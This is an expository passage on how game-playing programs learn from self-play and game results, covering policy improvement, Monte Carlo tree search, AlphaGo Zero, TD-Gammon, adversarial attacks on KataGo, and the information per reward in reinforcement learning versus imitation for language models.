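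These averages assume that the player returns to random play after the move in question. A player who picks the better-scoring move on every turn breaks that assumption, but a standard result about policy improvement shows that this player still does at least as well on average as a random one, as long as the opponent's policy stays fixed.

Let q(s, a) be the learner's expected result if it plays move a in position s and then follows its old policy π. The old value v(s) is the average of q(s, a) over the moves π might choose. The new policy, π′, always chooses the move with the highest q. The claim is that π′ does at least as well as π from every position.

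Suppose the learner uses π′ for its first move only and then returns to π. The highest of several numbers is at least as large as any average of them, so the expected result is at least v(s). Now suppose it uses π′ for its first two moves. By the same reasoning, using π′ instead of π for the second move cannot lower the expected result from any position s₂ the learner can reach by then. The change also doesn't affect how likely each s₂ is, because the first move is chosen as before and the opponent's policy is fixed. The same argument applies to each later move. If the game has a maximum length, π′ eventually makes all the moves, and the expected result is still at least v(s).

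With four stones and a random opponent, a random player wins 62.5% of the time. A player that uses the averages to choose its first move and then plays at random wins 75% of the time. A player that uses them on every turn always wins, because the opponent must leave one or two stones, which the player then takes.

This works only if the opponent is fixed. From 14 stones, the improved player makes the wrong first move but still beats a random opponent about 97% of the time, compared with 51% for a random player. It loses every game against a perfect opponent. In self-play, the opponent changes along with the learner, so showing that the improvement can be repeated requires a separate argument.

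### A test in backgammon

*On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) measured how much one step of policy improvement achieves in backgammon. For each promising move, the program played the game out many times with different dice rolls, using a fixed "base player" for both sides. It then made the move with the best average score, where a win counts for one, two or three points depending on how complete it is.

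Tesauro and Galperin graded the players on about 800 positions. TD-Gammon, a strong program, had already evaluated every legal play in these positions with its own playouts, so the researchers could estimate how many points a player lost with each move. The base players in this test were a random player and simple networks trained on an expert's data.

| Base player | Points lost per move without playouts | Points lost per move with playouts |
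|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.330 | 0.131 |
| Lin-1 | 0.040 | 0.0124 |
| Lin-2 (Lin-1 with added noise) | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Lin-3 | 0.0291 | 0.00749 |

Playouts between random players removed 60% of the random player's losses, but the resulting player was still poor. It lost about twice as much per move as Lin-2 did without playouts, and Lin-2 was roughly as good as a human beginner.

The trained networks gained more, cutting their losses by a factor of 3.2 to 3.9. In full games against TD-Gammon at its most basic level, Lin-1 lost 0.52 points per game without playouts and 0.01 with them. Exact policy improvement is guaranteed not to make a policy worse, but the gain could be small, and Tesauro and Galperin were surprised by how large it was.

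This bears directly on the comparison with imitation, because the networks had learned from an expert and simulated results then helped them play better without any new expert data. But the networks were very simple and may well have missed much of what the expert data could have taught them. They also learned nothing from the playouts, which only helped to choose the next move. Tesauro and Galperin were still investigating how to train a network on the playouts' average results.

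The playouts also took a lot of computation. Good moves in backgammon often differ by only about 0.01 points, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more playouts per move. Even after the program dropped unpromising moves early, choosing one move required about a million decisions by the base player, so the experiment ran on supercomputers.

For larger and slower networks, Tesauro and Galperin stopped each playout after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's own estimate of the result. This reduced one network's loss per move from 0.0152 to 0.00318, below the 0.005 to 0.006 they estimated for the best humans. An estimate can therefore replace the actual result if the estimator is good enough, and these networks had learned to estimate from the results of earlier self-play.

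### Searching beyond the next move

Playouts of this kind compare the moves available now, but the replies and everything after them still come from the base player. *Monte Carlo tree search* improves the later moves too. The program stores the positions it has reached in a tree, along with the number of visits to each one and the average result of each move. Every simulation starts from the current position and goes through the following steps:

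1. While the position is in the tree, the program chooses moves that have done well for the side to move or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it leaves the tree, it plays at random, or by some other fast policy, to the end of the game.
3. It adds the first new position to the tree and uses the result to update the averages of all the moves it made inside the tree.

In the common version called UCT, which Gelly and Silver describe, Black chooses the move a with the highest value of

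Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is Black's average result after the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the move, and c controls how strongly it favours moves with few trials. White subtracts the second term and chooses the move with the lowest value.

This search can correct the mistake at 14 stones. After the program leaves 13 stones, the simulated opponent at first leaves 12 or 11 equally often. Leaving 12 does better, so the opponent chooses it increasingly often, and the average for leaving 13 falls. With unlimited simulations, UCT's averages converge to the values under perfect play, so the random playouts only have to give the search a useful start. In a game as large as Go, however, a real search always stops long before it reaches perfect play.

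### When a stronger player gives worse playouts

A stronger player does not necessarily produce more useful playouts. *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (Gelly and Silver, 2007) compared three playout policies on the 9x9 Go board: a random one, a handcrafted one from the program MoGo, and one learned from self-play. With little added randomness, the learned policy beat each of the others by a wide margin in direct play. Each policy was then used for the playouts in a search that ran 5,000 simulations per move and played against the program GnuGo at its lowest level. The search won 48.6% of its games with the handcrafted policy, 9.4% with the learned policy and 8.9% with the random policy. The difference between the learned and random policies is well within the margin of error.

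Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, explain this by distinguishing strength from balance. A strong policy makes small mistakes, while a balanced policy can make large ones as long as Black's and White's mistakes cancel out on average. For playouts, balance matters more. Suppose Black loses 0.1 points per move on average through mistakes and White loses 0.2. Both play well, but over 50 moves each, the average result shifts 5 points in Black's favour. If both lose 0.5 points per move, they play much worse, but the average result is the same as under perfect play.

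To test this, Silver and Tesauro trained several policies for small boards and rated each one twice, once when it chose moves itself and once when it supplied 100 playouts for every legal move. These are the ratings on the 6x6 board, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Policy | Playing directly | Used for playouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 970 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 games | 531 | 1104 |
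| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 games | 850 | 1023 |
| Trained for balance | 658 | 1301 |

The longer training made the policy stronger but its playouts worse, probably because the policy had become too predictable for its playouts to cover a wide enough range of continuations. The player that used random playouts had a higher rating (970) than any of the trained policies playing directly.

The trained policies were simple, though, with only 107 adjustable numbers for small patterns of stones. The balanced policy also learned from good estimates of position values, which another program had calculated with 10,000 simulations each.

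Balance also helps explain why random games are informative. Random players blunder constantly, but Black and White blunder in much the same way, so an advantage in the position can still show up in the average result. Gelly and Silver suggest a related reason, that random play covers many possible futures, while a predictable policy covers only one, which may be wrong.

Knowledge can still improve playouts. In an artificial game with five moves in each position, James and colleagues found that a policy that chose the best move 60% of the time gave better playouts than a random one. In another test, a policy that consistently favoured a wrong move did worse than random. They used only single-player tests, so they did not examine whether two players' mistakes cancel.

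### When random games teach nothing

Random playouts can rank moves only if every playout produces a result and better moves get better average results. These two requirements lead to four conditions.

Play has to end, and the rules have to score whatever position the players reach. In Go, AlphaGo Zero used a move limit to ensure that games ended and Tromp-Taylor rules to score them. Brügmann's ban on filling eyes also helps games end, because random players who fill in their own eyes lose whole groups and then play on the emptied points, which can prolong the game for a very long time.

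Random play has to reach different results often enough to show which moves are better. For example, a lock with a six-digit code opens only when all six digits are right. If the first digit is correct, random guesses for the other five open the lock once in 100,000 attempts, and if it is wrong they never do. A program that tries each first digit a thousand times will almost certainly fail all ten thousand times and learn nothing about which digit to choose. The lock still meets the first two conditions, since every attempt ends and has a clear result. James and colleagues similarly warn that random playouts provide almost no information when there are extremely many possible situations.

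Finally, the value of a move must not depend on a single reply that random players rarely find. Suppose Black threatens to capture a large group, and only one of White's 20 legal replies saves the group and leaves Black worse off. A random White player misses that reply 95% of the time, so the threat looks excellent. Gobble kept making such threats, which any competent opponent would answer, and Brügmann considered them the most important reason for its losses in the endgame.

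Random games overrate a losing move more when they are less likely to find the reply that refutes it. In the stone game, every losing move that leaves at least two stones has exactly one correct reply, but the averages still rank the moves correctly up to 13 stones. This is because the opponent has only two possible replies, so random play finds the correct one half the time. On a Go board with 200 legal moves, a random player finds the only correct reply once in 200 playouts on average, and a tree search has to try that reply often enough before its average for the losing move begins to fall.

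## How repeated self-play produces strong play

A player that relies on averages from random playouts chooses the wrong move at 14 stones, however many playouts it runs. It needs results from better-played games, which the program can produce by playing two copies of the improved player against each other.

### Later rounds of the stone game

Each copy always leaves its opponent the pile with the lower average, so every starting position leads to one fixed game.

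| Stones left | Correct move | Improved player's move | Result for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | none | leave 10 | loss |
| 13 | leave 12 | leave 12 | win |
| 14 | leave 12 | leave 13 | loss |
| 15 | none | leave 13 | loss |
| 16 | leave 15 | leave 15 | win |
| 17 | leave 15 | leave 16 | loss |

At 14 stones, the program now needs to play only one game after each move to choose between them. Its opponent loses if the program leaves 12 stones and wins if it leaves 13. With the new results, the program also corrects its move at 17.

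At 16, simulated games between copies of the earlier player don't show which move is right. Leaving 15 is correct, but leaving 14 also wins because the opposing copy then makes its usual mistake. Suppose the second-round player chooses between these two moves at random. It plays correctly at 14, so in games between two copies of it, leaving 14 loses and leaving 15 wins. The third round therefore finds the right move at 16.

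The guarantee for a single step of policy improvement assumed a fixed opponent, but in self-play the opponent changes along with the player. Repetition still works in the stone game, for a different reason. If a player chooses correctly in every winnable position with 13 or fewer stones, games between its copies from 13 or fewer stones end as they would between perfect players. Both moves at 14 stones lead to such games, so the results show which move is better. Each round extends correct play to at least one more pile size without making play at smaller sizes worse, so the player becomes perfect after enough rounds.

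This argument assumes that the program tries every move in every position. A program that learns only from the games it happens to play can miss an error. From 16 stones, the two copies leave 15, 13, 12, 10, 9, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0. The first player always wins, and because the copies never reach 14, these games contain no evidence of the program's mistake there. An opponent who answered 15 by leaving 14 would beat the program.

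### AlphaGo Zero step by step

Go has far too many positions to try them all, so AlphaGo Zero needs a neural network that can generalise from the positions it has seen. The network starts with random parameters, θ. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The network takes a position s and gives a probability to each move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. A result of +1 is a win for the player to move and −1 is a loss.
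2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations from s. Inside the tree, each simulation follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a). Q is the average of the network's estimates for positions reached through that move. U is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. At a new position, the simulation stops and the network's estimate goes into the averages along the path.
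3. The search converts its visits into probabilities, π, where π for a move is proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the most visited moves dominate.
4. The program draws a move from π and does the same for the other side until the game ends and the rules give the winner, z.
5. Training changes θ to reduce the loss, (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖², over many stored positions.

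Suppose the search visits three moves 800, 600 and 200 times. With τ = 1, π is (0.5, 0.375, 0.125). If the network gave these moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the middle term of the loss, −π·log p, would be 1.22. It would fall to its minimum of 0.97 if the network's probabilities matched π. If the network estimated v = 0.1 and the player went on to win, (z − v)² would be 0.81. The last term, c‖θ‖², penalises large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise quirks of its training data.

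The move predictor learns by imitating the search. Its part of the loss is the same log-loss that an imitator of human games minimises. But the search is not a fixed overseer, because a better network makes it stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to copy. Silver and colleagues therefore describe the search as a policy improvement operator.

This loop depends on training v to predict the winner of each game, z. Without (z − v)² in the loss, v would start as an arbitrary number and nothing would make it more accurate. The search would mostly average arbitrary numbers, and the network would learn to copy the moves those numbers happened to favour. With the term included, v moves towards the average result of the program's own games, so the search can prefer moves that tend to win. AlphaGo Zero therefore trains its move predictor to imitate the search and trains v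 on game results, which improve the move predictor mostly through the search.

### What the Go matches compare

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised processors while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

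However, this score is weak evidence about imitation, because AlphaGo Lee had also learned partly from self-play and its networks had an older design. In tests on a fixed set of games, a newer type of network improved AlphaGo's rating by over 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games), and merging its two networks into one added around 600 more.

A more informative comparison is with the human-trained network of the same design, which was ahead early in training but lost to AlphaGo Zero within the first 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting who would win between professionals, but that is a different skill from choosing moves.

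Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for about 40 days on 29 million self-play games. They rated it in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

At the end of training, AlphaGo Zero with search was still rated 2,130 points above its network alone, which had been trained to copy the search. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human data and hand-designed features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The match does not isolate the effect of human data, because the two programs also differed in other ways, but it shows that a program trained without human games could beat one that had used them.

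During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to choose previously unknown variations over them. A learner that only imitated human games would have had no examples of these variations. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from humans, mastering ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in training.

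### One network trained both ways

The original AlphaGo offers a closer comparison of imitation and results, because its developers applied them to the same network in turn. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go server. For each position s and human move a, they changed the network's parameters in the direction

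∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ,

which makes the human's move more probable. They then copied the network, with parameters now called ρ, and let it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. For each of its own moves, they changed the parameters in the direction

z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ.

The formulas are almost the same, but in the second, a is the network's own move and z is the result of the game. The move becomes more probable after a win (z = +1) and less probable after a loss (z = −1). Good moves in lost games also become less probable, but these errors tend to average out over many games.

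The network trained on results won more than 80% of its games against the imitator it started from. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi. Some of that difference comes from starting with a better imitator, but the games against that imitator isolate the effect of the second stage of training well, because the only new data in that stage were the network's own games and their results.

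Inside AlphaGo's search, however, the policy trained to imitate humans was a better source of candidate moves than the policy trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, while training on game results concentrates on a single best move. A policy can therefore become stronger on its own but less useful to a search, much as stronger policies sometimes gave worse playouts.

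Self-play also helped AlphaGo learn to evaluate positions. When DeepMind trained a value network on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on games from the training data but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network had memorised games instead of learning what makes a position good. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The network trained on these positions had an error of 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

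This experiment changed the players, the number of games and the sampling method together, so it doesn't show that a self-play result is more informative than a human one. At about 150 moves per game, 30 million human positions come from only about 200,000 games, so taking one position from each would leave a small dataset. Self-play's advantage here was that the program could produce as many separate results as training required.

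### Backgammon and its dice

Learning from scratch by self-play had already worked in backgammon 25 years before AlphaGo Zero. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, trained a network to estimate White's chance of winning and used it to choose both sides' moves. If Pₜ is the estimate at step t, training changes the network's parameters w by

Δw = α(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) · Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Pₖ,

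where the sum runs over all steps k from 1 to t, α is a small step size and ∇Pₖ is the direction that raises the estimate at step k. If White's estimated chance rises from 0.5 to 0.6, training raises the earlier estimates slightly. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly this correction fades for earlier positions. At the end, the actual result takes the place of the next estimate. Information about who won thus enters at the last position and spreads to earlier ones, partly over many games.

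For comparison, Tesauro trained identical networks on more than 15,000 positions in which a human expert, Tesauro himself, had marked the best move. The best self-play network won 66.2% of its games against the commercial program Gammontool, and the best expert-trained network won 59.4%. In 10,000 games between the two, the self-play network won 55%. As in Go, the expert-trained networks agreed with human choices more often than the self-play networks did on the main set of test positions, but played worse. A stronger player's choices might have produced a better imitator, though.

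The self-play network also tied with Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Neurogammon had learned from expert choices and received hand-designed features as input, such as the strength of a blockade, while the self-play network received only the positions of the pieces. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that adding Neurogammon's features to self-play networks produced TD-Gammon, which far surpassed Neurogammon. Version 2.1 finished only one point behind the former world champion Bill Robertie over 40 games. Human knowledge of which features matter was still valuable, even though the program no longer copied human moves.

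TD-Gammon also exposed a mistake that experts shared. For about 30 years, almost all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which puts a single piece on an important point and risks a hit. In TD-Gammon's playouts, splitting the two rearmost pieces did better. A few top players tried this and did well, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments. A model trained to imitate the earlier experts would have slotted too, even at a low sampling temperature.

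Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that much of the success was due to backgammon itself. They supported this with a far cruder method. They started with a champion network whose parameters were all zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and had the two play a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, they moved the champion's parameters 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program trained on expert choices. Their best players won about 45%.

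They attributed this to several features of the game. The dice lead to varied positions, draws are impossible, and even games played with random moves end. As long as the two sides can still hit each other's pieces, each side's chance of winning typically stays between about 15% and 85%, so most moves can still affect who wins. If an early blunder decided the game, a learner would learn little from the moves that followed.

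Another of their experiments supports self-play more directly. They had the champion and each challenger play a fixed third player, and changed the champion only if it lost every game and the challenger won every game. Learning was fast at first against a weak opponent but slowed as wins became routine, and it was slow at first against a strong one because wins were rare. When the champion itself served as the opponent, self-play automatically supplied a player of about the right strength, so learning stayed fast throughout and the final player was better.

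Tesauro replied that the crude method had not matched his. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (Tesauro, 1998), he reported that his 1992 network of the same size won nearly 56% of its games against Pubeval. He estimated the difference at 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated Pollack and Blair's experiment, the network won 41% of its games and seemed to have learned only a simple weighted sum of the board's features.

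The reply shows that the learning method mattered, but the point about backgammon still largely holds. Tesauro himself had called the dice a key ingredient in 1995. He warned that in a game without chance, a program might see only a narrow range of positions and learn a terrible strategy that looks fine when the program plays itself. AlphaGo Zero later succeeded at Go, which has no element of chance, so dice aren't necessary. But it sampled its self-play moves from the search probabilities instead of always playing the most probable move, which gave its games some of the variety that dice give to backgammon.

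### Wins and losses alone in a hidden game

Recent work on Generals.io, an online strategy game, tests self-play with even fewer of the favourable conditions. Each player tries to capture the other's general on a grid that is mostly hidden, and both players move at once. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program that received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for intermediate achievements such as gaining territory. It played only against its current self and saw no human games.

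After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the Generals.io program joined the public two-player ladder for two months and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best of all time, and 32 to 18 against another top player. The program used a different algorithm from AlphaGo Zero's, without search, but it shows that learning from results in self-play can also work in games with imperfect information.

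The standard game, however, was too hard to start with. The generals begin at least 17 steps apart, and a random player so rarely finds and captures the enemy general that wins and losses give almost no guidance. The developers therefore began with generals 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the distance in stages. The program moved to the next stage only after winning at least 60% of 512 games against a random player. It learned without being shown how to play, though people had set up the early games so that weak players could win them.

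Straka and colleagues also tested whether intermediate rewards designed by people would help. In a smaller experiment, programs trained with these rewards led those trained only on wins and losses by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48. The extra rewards sped up early learning, but the shrinking lead suggests that wins and losses may be enough with more training. The experiment did not run long enough to settle this.

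### Going round in circles

A program can learn to beat its latest version without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version always plays rock, the second can beat it by always playing paper, the third can beat the second with scissors, and the fourth can beat the third with rock. The fourth version is then the same as the first. This happens because the best action in rock-paper-scissors depends on what the opponent does, unlike in the stone game, where a winning move works against every opponent.

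One remedy is to train against an average of past play, as in *fictitious play*. If the program starts with rock, its best reply is paper. Its history is then half rock and half paper, and paper is still the best reply. After that second paper, the history is one rock and two papers, and scissors does as well as paper. The program keeps switching, but the shares of rock, paper and scissors in its history approach one third each, and no opponent can beat that mixture on average.

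A short calculation shows why averaging helps. Let u(a, b) be the payoff of action a against b, and let b₁, …, b_T be the program's actions over T rounds. Someone who had always played a against them would have earned, on average,

[u(a, b₁) + … + u(a, b_T)] / T.

The average payoff a fixed action would have earned over T rounds of self-play is also its expected payoff against an opponent who picks one of the T past actions at random. In a symmetric zero-sum game, two copies of a player earn zero against each other on average. If the program's regret is small enough that no fixed action would have earned more than 0.01 per round above zero, then no action can earn more than 0.01 per round against its average play, though the latest version may still be easy to beat. This guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum, because in other games two copies could both do badly even if neither had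 a better choice.

Real programs use looser forms of averaging. The first AlphaGo trained against earlier versions of itself to keep it from adapting too closely to its current version. The Generals.io program trained only against its current version, but the developers deployed a running average of its parameters over roughly the last 1,000 training rounds. From round 4,000 onwards, this averaged version was stronger than the latest version in every comparison, by a mean of 65 Elo points. The calculation above applies to averaging play rather than parameters, but averaging parameters may similarly preserve replies to opponents that the latest version no longer meets.

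### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

Repeated self-play can also leave large errors in a very strong player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. Each adversary started from random parameters and trained on games against a fixed version of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

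The first adversary beat a version of KataGo that used no search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. When the game ended, Tromp-Taylor scoring gave KataGo no points for a large area because a few enemy stones remained there. The researchers added a rule against such passes and trained another adversary, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then overlook the danger of losing them all.

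The second adversary won 95.7% of its games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% against the original KataGo using 10 million steps per move. Human experts learned to use the adversary's strategy. Yet the adversary loses to most amateurs, because it is good at little besides exploiting KataGo. Strong play can therefore still be part of a cycle, in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

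The likely explanation is the same as in the stone game, where two copies starting from 16 never reached 14 and so never discovered their mistake there. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find the exploits that are easy to discover. Rings of this kind were probably rare in KataGo's own games, since neither side had much reason to build or attack them. This is a weakness in the choice of opponents more than in game results as a learning signal, because the adversary also learned its strategy from games. Its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

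KataGo's failure qualifies the claim that a learner can turn results into better moves. Learning from results improves play in the positions that training reaches and in others that the network treats similarly, but a high rating or a long run of self-play wins doesn't show which positions are missing. Human demonstrations might have supplied something that KataGo's own games lacked, because people easily handle the positions where it failed. They would help only if the records contained enough of those positions.

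KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this by training the adversary further against the retrained versions. A new attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 search steps per move. The developer also added positions from that attack, but another adversary, which used a larger ring, won 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 steps. These win rates are lower than those of the original attack, so the extra training probably made such attacks harder to find, but KataGo still could not handle rings in general.

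## How much information a result carries and where it comes from

AlphaGo Zero became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo, although the only thing it learned from outside its own network and search was who won each game. A win or loss carries at most one *bit*, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A demonstrated move can carry far more. If a position has 250 legal moves and the learner considers them all equally likely, seeing which one the overseer chooses gives it log₂ 250, or about 8 bits.

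AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million games, so their final results contain at most 4.9 million bits in total, or about 0.6 megabytes. The 30 million human positions that trained the original AlphaGo could contain up to 240 million bits, about 50 times as much. Some simulations inside AlphaGo Zero's search also reached the end of a game and supplied exact results, each adding at most one bit to its total.

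### What the bits describe

The number of bits doesn't show what the information is about. A demonstration gives information about the overseer, which may not help a learner play better. Suppose a professional always starts in one of the four corners of a symmetrical board. The corners are equally good, yet the choice between them can carry two bits. A learner could study a thousand games to predict this habit without playing any better. A result instead gives information about how the game goes when these particular players play it.

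The two kinds of information overlap because professionals mostly play good moves, so anyone who learns their habits also learns a lot about Go. They differ where the overseer is wrong. If players keep falling into the same trap, learning from more records of their moves only reinforces the mistake, but the mistake does show up in the results of games.

The post *bits per sample*, on Dwarkesh Patel's blog, makes a similar point about language models. A model that trains on a sentence that begins "Bob's favorite color is" has to learn from whatever colour the writer put next, although this won't help it predict another Bob's favourite. The post argues that reinforcement learning supplies fewer bits than copying text, but that these bits are more valuable because they concern whether the model did the task.

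AlphaGo Zero also gets many more bits per game than the result alone provides. Its move predictor copies the search's preferences in every position, which can supply up to 1,600 bits in a 200-move game. These bits describe the search, which relies on a value estimate trained on results, so a small amount of information about who won can change a much larger amount of information about which moves to copy.

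### Why even matches are informative

A win or loss carries a full bit only if the learner couldn't have guessed it. If the chance of success is p, the average information in a result is its *entropy*,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

| Chance of success | Average bits per result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a player that wins one game in a thousand also gets only 0.011 bits per game on average. A win carries log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, but nearly all the games end in the expected loss. *sft v rl* (2025), a collection of comments on this subject, includes Rishabh Agarwal's point that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. He is right that successes don't all count equally, but that doesn't make them more frequent.

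Self-play keeps results informative because two copies of the same player each win about half their games. Against a fixed opponent, results become less informative as the learner improves. With a lead of 800 rating points, the learner wins about 99% of games and gets 0.08 bits of information from each. This fits Pollack and Blair's finding that backgammon players kept learning quickly against an evenly matched opponent. For the same reason, practice problems are most informative when a learner solves them about half the time.

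Evenly matched players don't always produce informative results. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so their results carry no information. In a game without chance, two copies of a player that never vary their moves will repeat the same game, so they get no new information after the first one.

Outside self-play, a learner can start with a very low chance of success. *bits per sample* uses the example of a model that gives the word "blue" a probability of 0.001% after "The sky is". If training shows the model the right word, it gets about 16.6 bits. If it has to guess and is told only "right" or "wrong", it gets about 0.0002 bits per guess on average. Learning is also erratic at low success rates. With a 0.1% chance of success, a batch of 256 attempts contains no successes 77% of the time, and otherwise one or two successes determine most of what the model learns from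 the batch.

### Finding the moves that mattered

Even when a result carries a full bit, the learner can't tell from it which moves to change. Suppose Black wins after making 95 good moves and 5 bad ones. The rule used to train AlphaGo's policy network on results makes all 100 more probable. Working out how much each move contributed to the result is called *credit assignment*.

Averaging the results of many games can show which move is better, but slowly. Suppose one move gives Black a 51% chance of winning and another gives 50%. By the formula used earlier for playouts, a program needs about 20,000 games with each move before the difference clearly stands out from chance. If the better move gives 60%, about 200 games with each are enough. A program therefore needs far fewer games to detect a blunder than to tell which of two reasonable moves is better.

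A program can learn faster which moves affected the result by evaluating positions during the game. If its estimated chance of winning falls from 60% to 35% after one move, that move was probably the main cause of a later loss. Tesauro's backgammon network and AlphaGo Zero both learned such estimates from their own games, so the results of earlier games helped them interpret later ones.

### The debate over bits per attempt

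In 2025, researchers began to debate what these limits mean for language models that learn from whether their final answers are correct. *LoRA Without Regret*, published that September by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares supervised learning with policy gradient methods. In supervised learning, a model copies given answers and gets information from every token (a word or piece of a word). Policy gradient methods, which make the steps of successful attempts more probable, get only about one bit per attempt. If an attempt has thousands of tokens, that is roughly a thousandth as much information per token.

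The argument starts from the change that one attempt makes to the model, G = S · A. S is the direction that would make the attempt's own tokens more probable, and A, the *advantage*, is a number that depends on how good the result was. Suppose the learner doesn't know the rule R that decides the rewards. S depends only on what the model wrote, so all the information about R comes through A. If A can take B different values, then

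I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ B,

where the left side is the information that the change gives about R, given everything that happened earlier in training. With two possible values, the limit is one bit, however long the attempt or large the model.

Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this using *LoRA*, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. At one bit per attempt, training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each should supply at most 320,000 bits, so a small set of added parameters should be able to hold everything the model learns. Training about 3 million added parameters for Llama-3.1-8B did work as well as training all the model's parameters. However, the company also cites evidence that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the added parameters could hold around 6 million bits. The result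 is therefore as consistent with ten bits per attempt as with one.

Estimates for copying text are no more precise. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4's capacity at about 3 bits per token of training text, assuming a trillion parameters that each hold roughly 30 bits. If each parameter held 2 bits, the estimate would fall to 0.2 bits per token.

Thinking Machines notes that the limit may hold only for policy gradient methods, since a program that learns to predict its surroundings could learn much more from each attempt. *bits per sample* gives the example of an entrepreneur who starts a second company having learned far more from the first than whether it succeeded. Susan Zhang, also quoted in *sft v rl*, objects that the limit of one bit per attempt comes from giving a single yes-or-no reward at the end, and that rewards for intermediate steps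 would remove it.

Someone still has to produce those intermediate rewards. *An on-policy, sample-efficient NLP post-training approach not requiring verification*, a LessWrong post, points out that even people struggle to rate whether one step of an argument is promising. If they could do it without working through the idea, research would be much easier. The post suggests letting a model see the solution and grade its own earlier attempt token by token. This is close to what LEAP did with a teacher that knew where the mug was. The post's author had not yet tried the method at scale.

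*On-Policy Distillation*, published by Thinking Machines in October 2025, proposed using a stronger model as the grader. It compares learning from results to playing chess without a coach, and copying a stronger model to watching a grandmaster reach positions that a beginner never sees. In its method, the student model writes its own answers, as in DAgger, and the stronger model grades each token by how likely it would have been to produce that token itself.

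To compare the two signals, the company first trained the model Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems using only the correctness of its answers. The resulting model then taught a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for learning from results, and the whole process took 50 to 100 times less computation. In another run, the copy trained on a single maths problem and still roughly matched the teacher on a competition test. One problem contains little mathematics, so the copy probably learned the teacher's general way of reasoning from the grades.

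This is strong evidence that imitation transfers skill more efficiently, but the teacher had acquired its extra skill from results. Thinking Machines' explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, which is easy to pass on once found. As with SPIN, the student has nothing left to learn once it matches its teacher.

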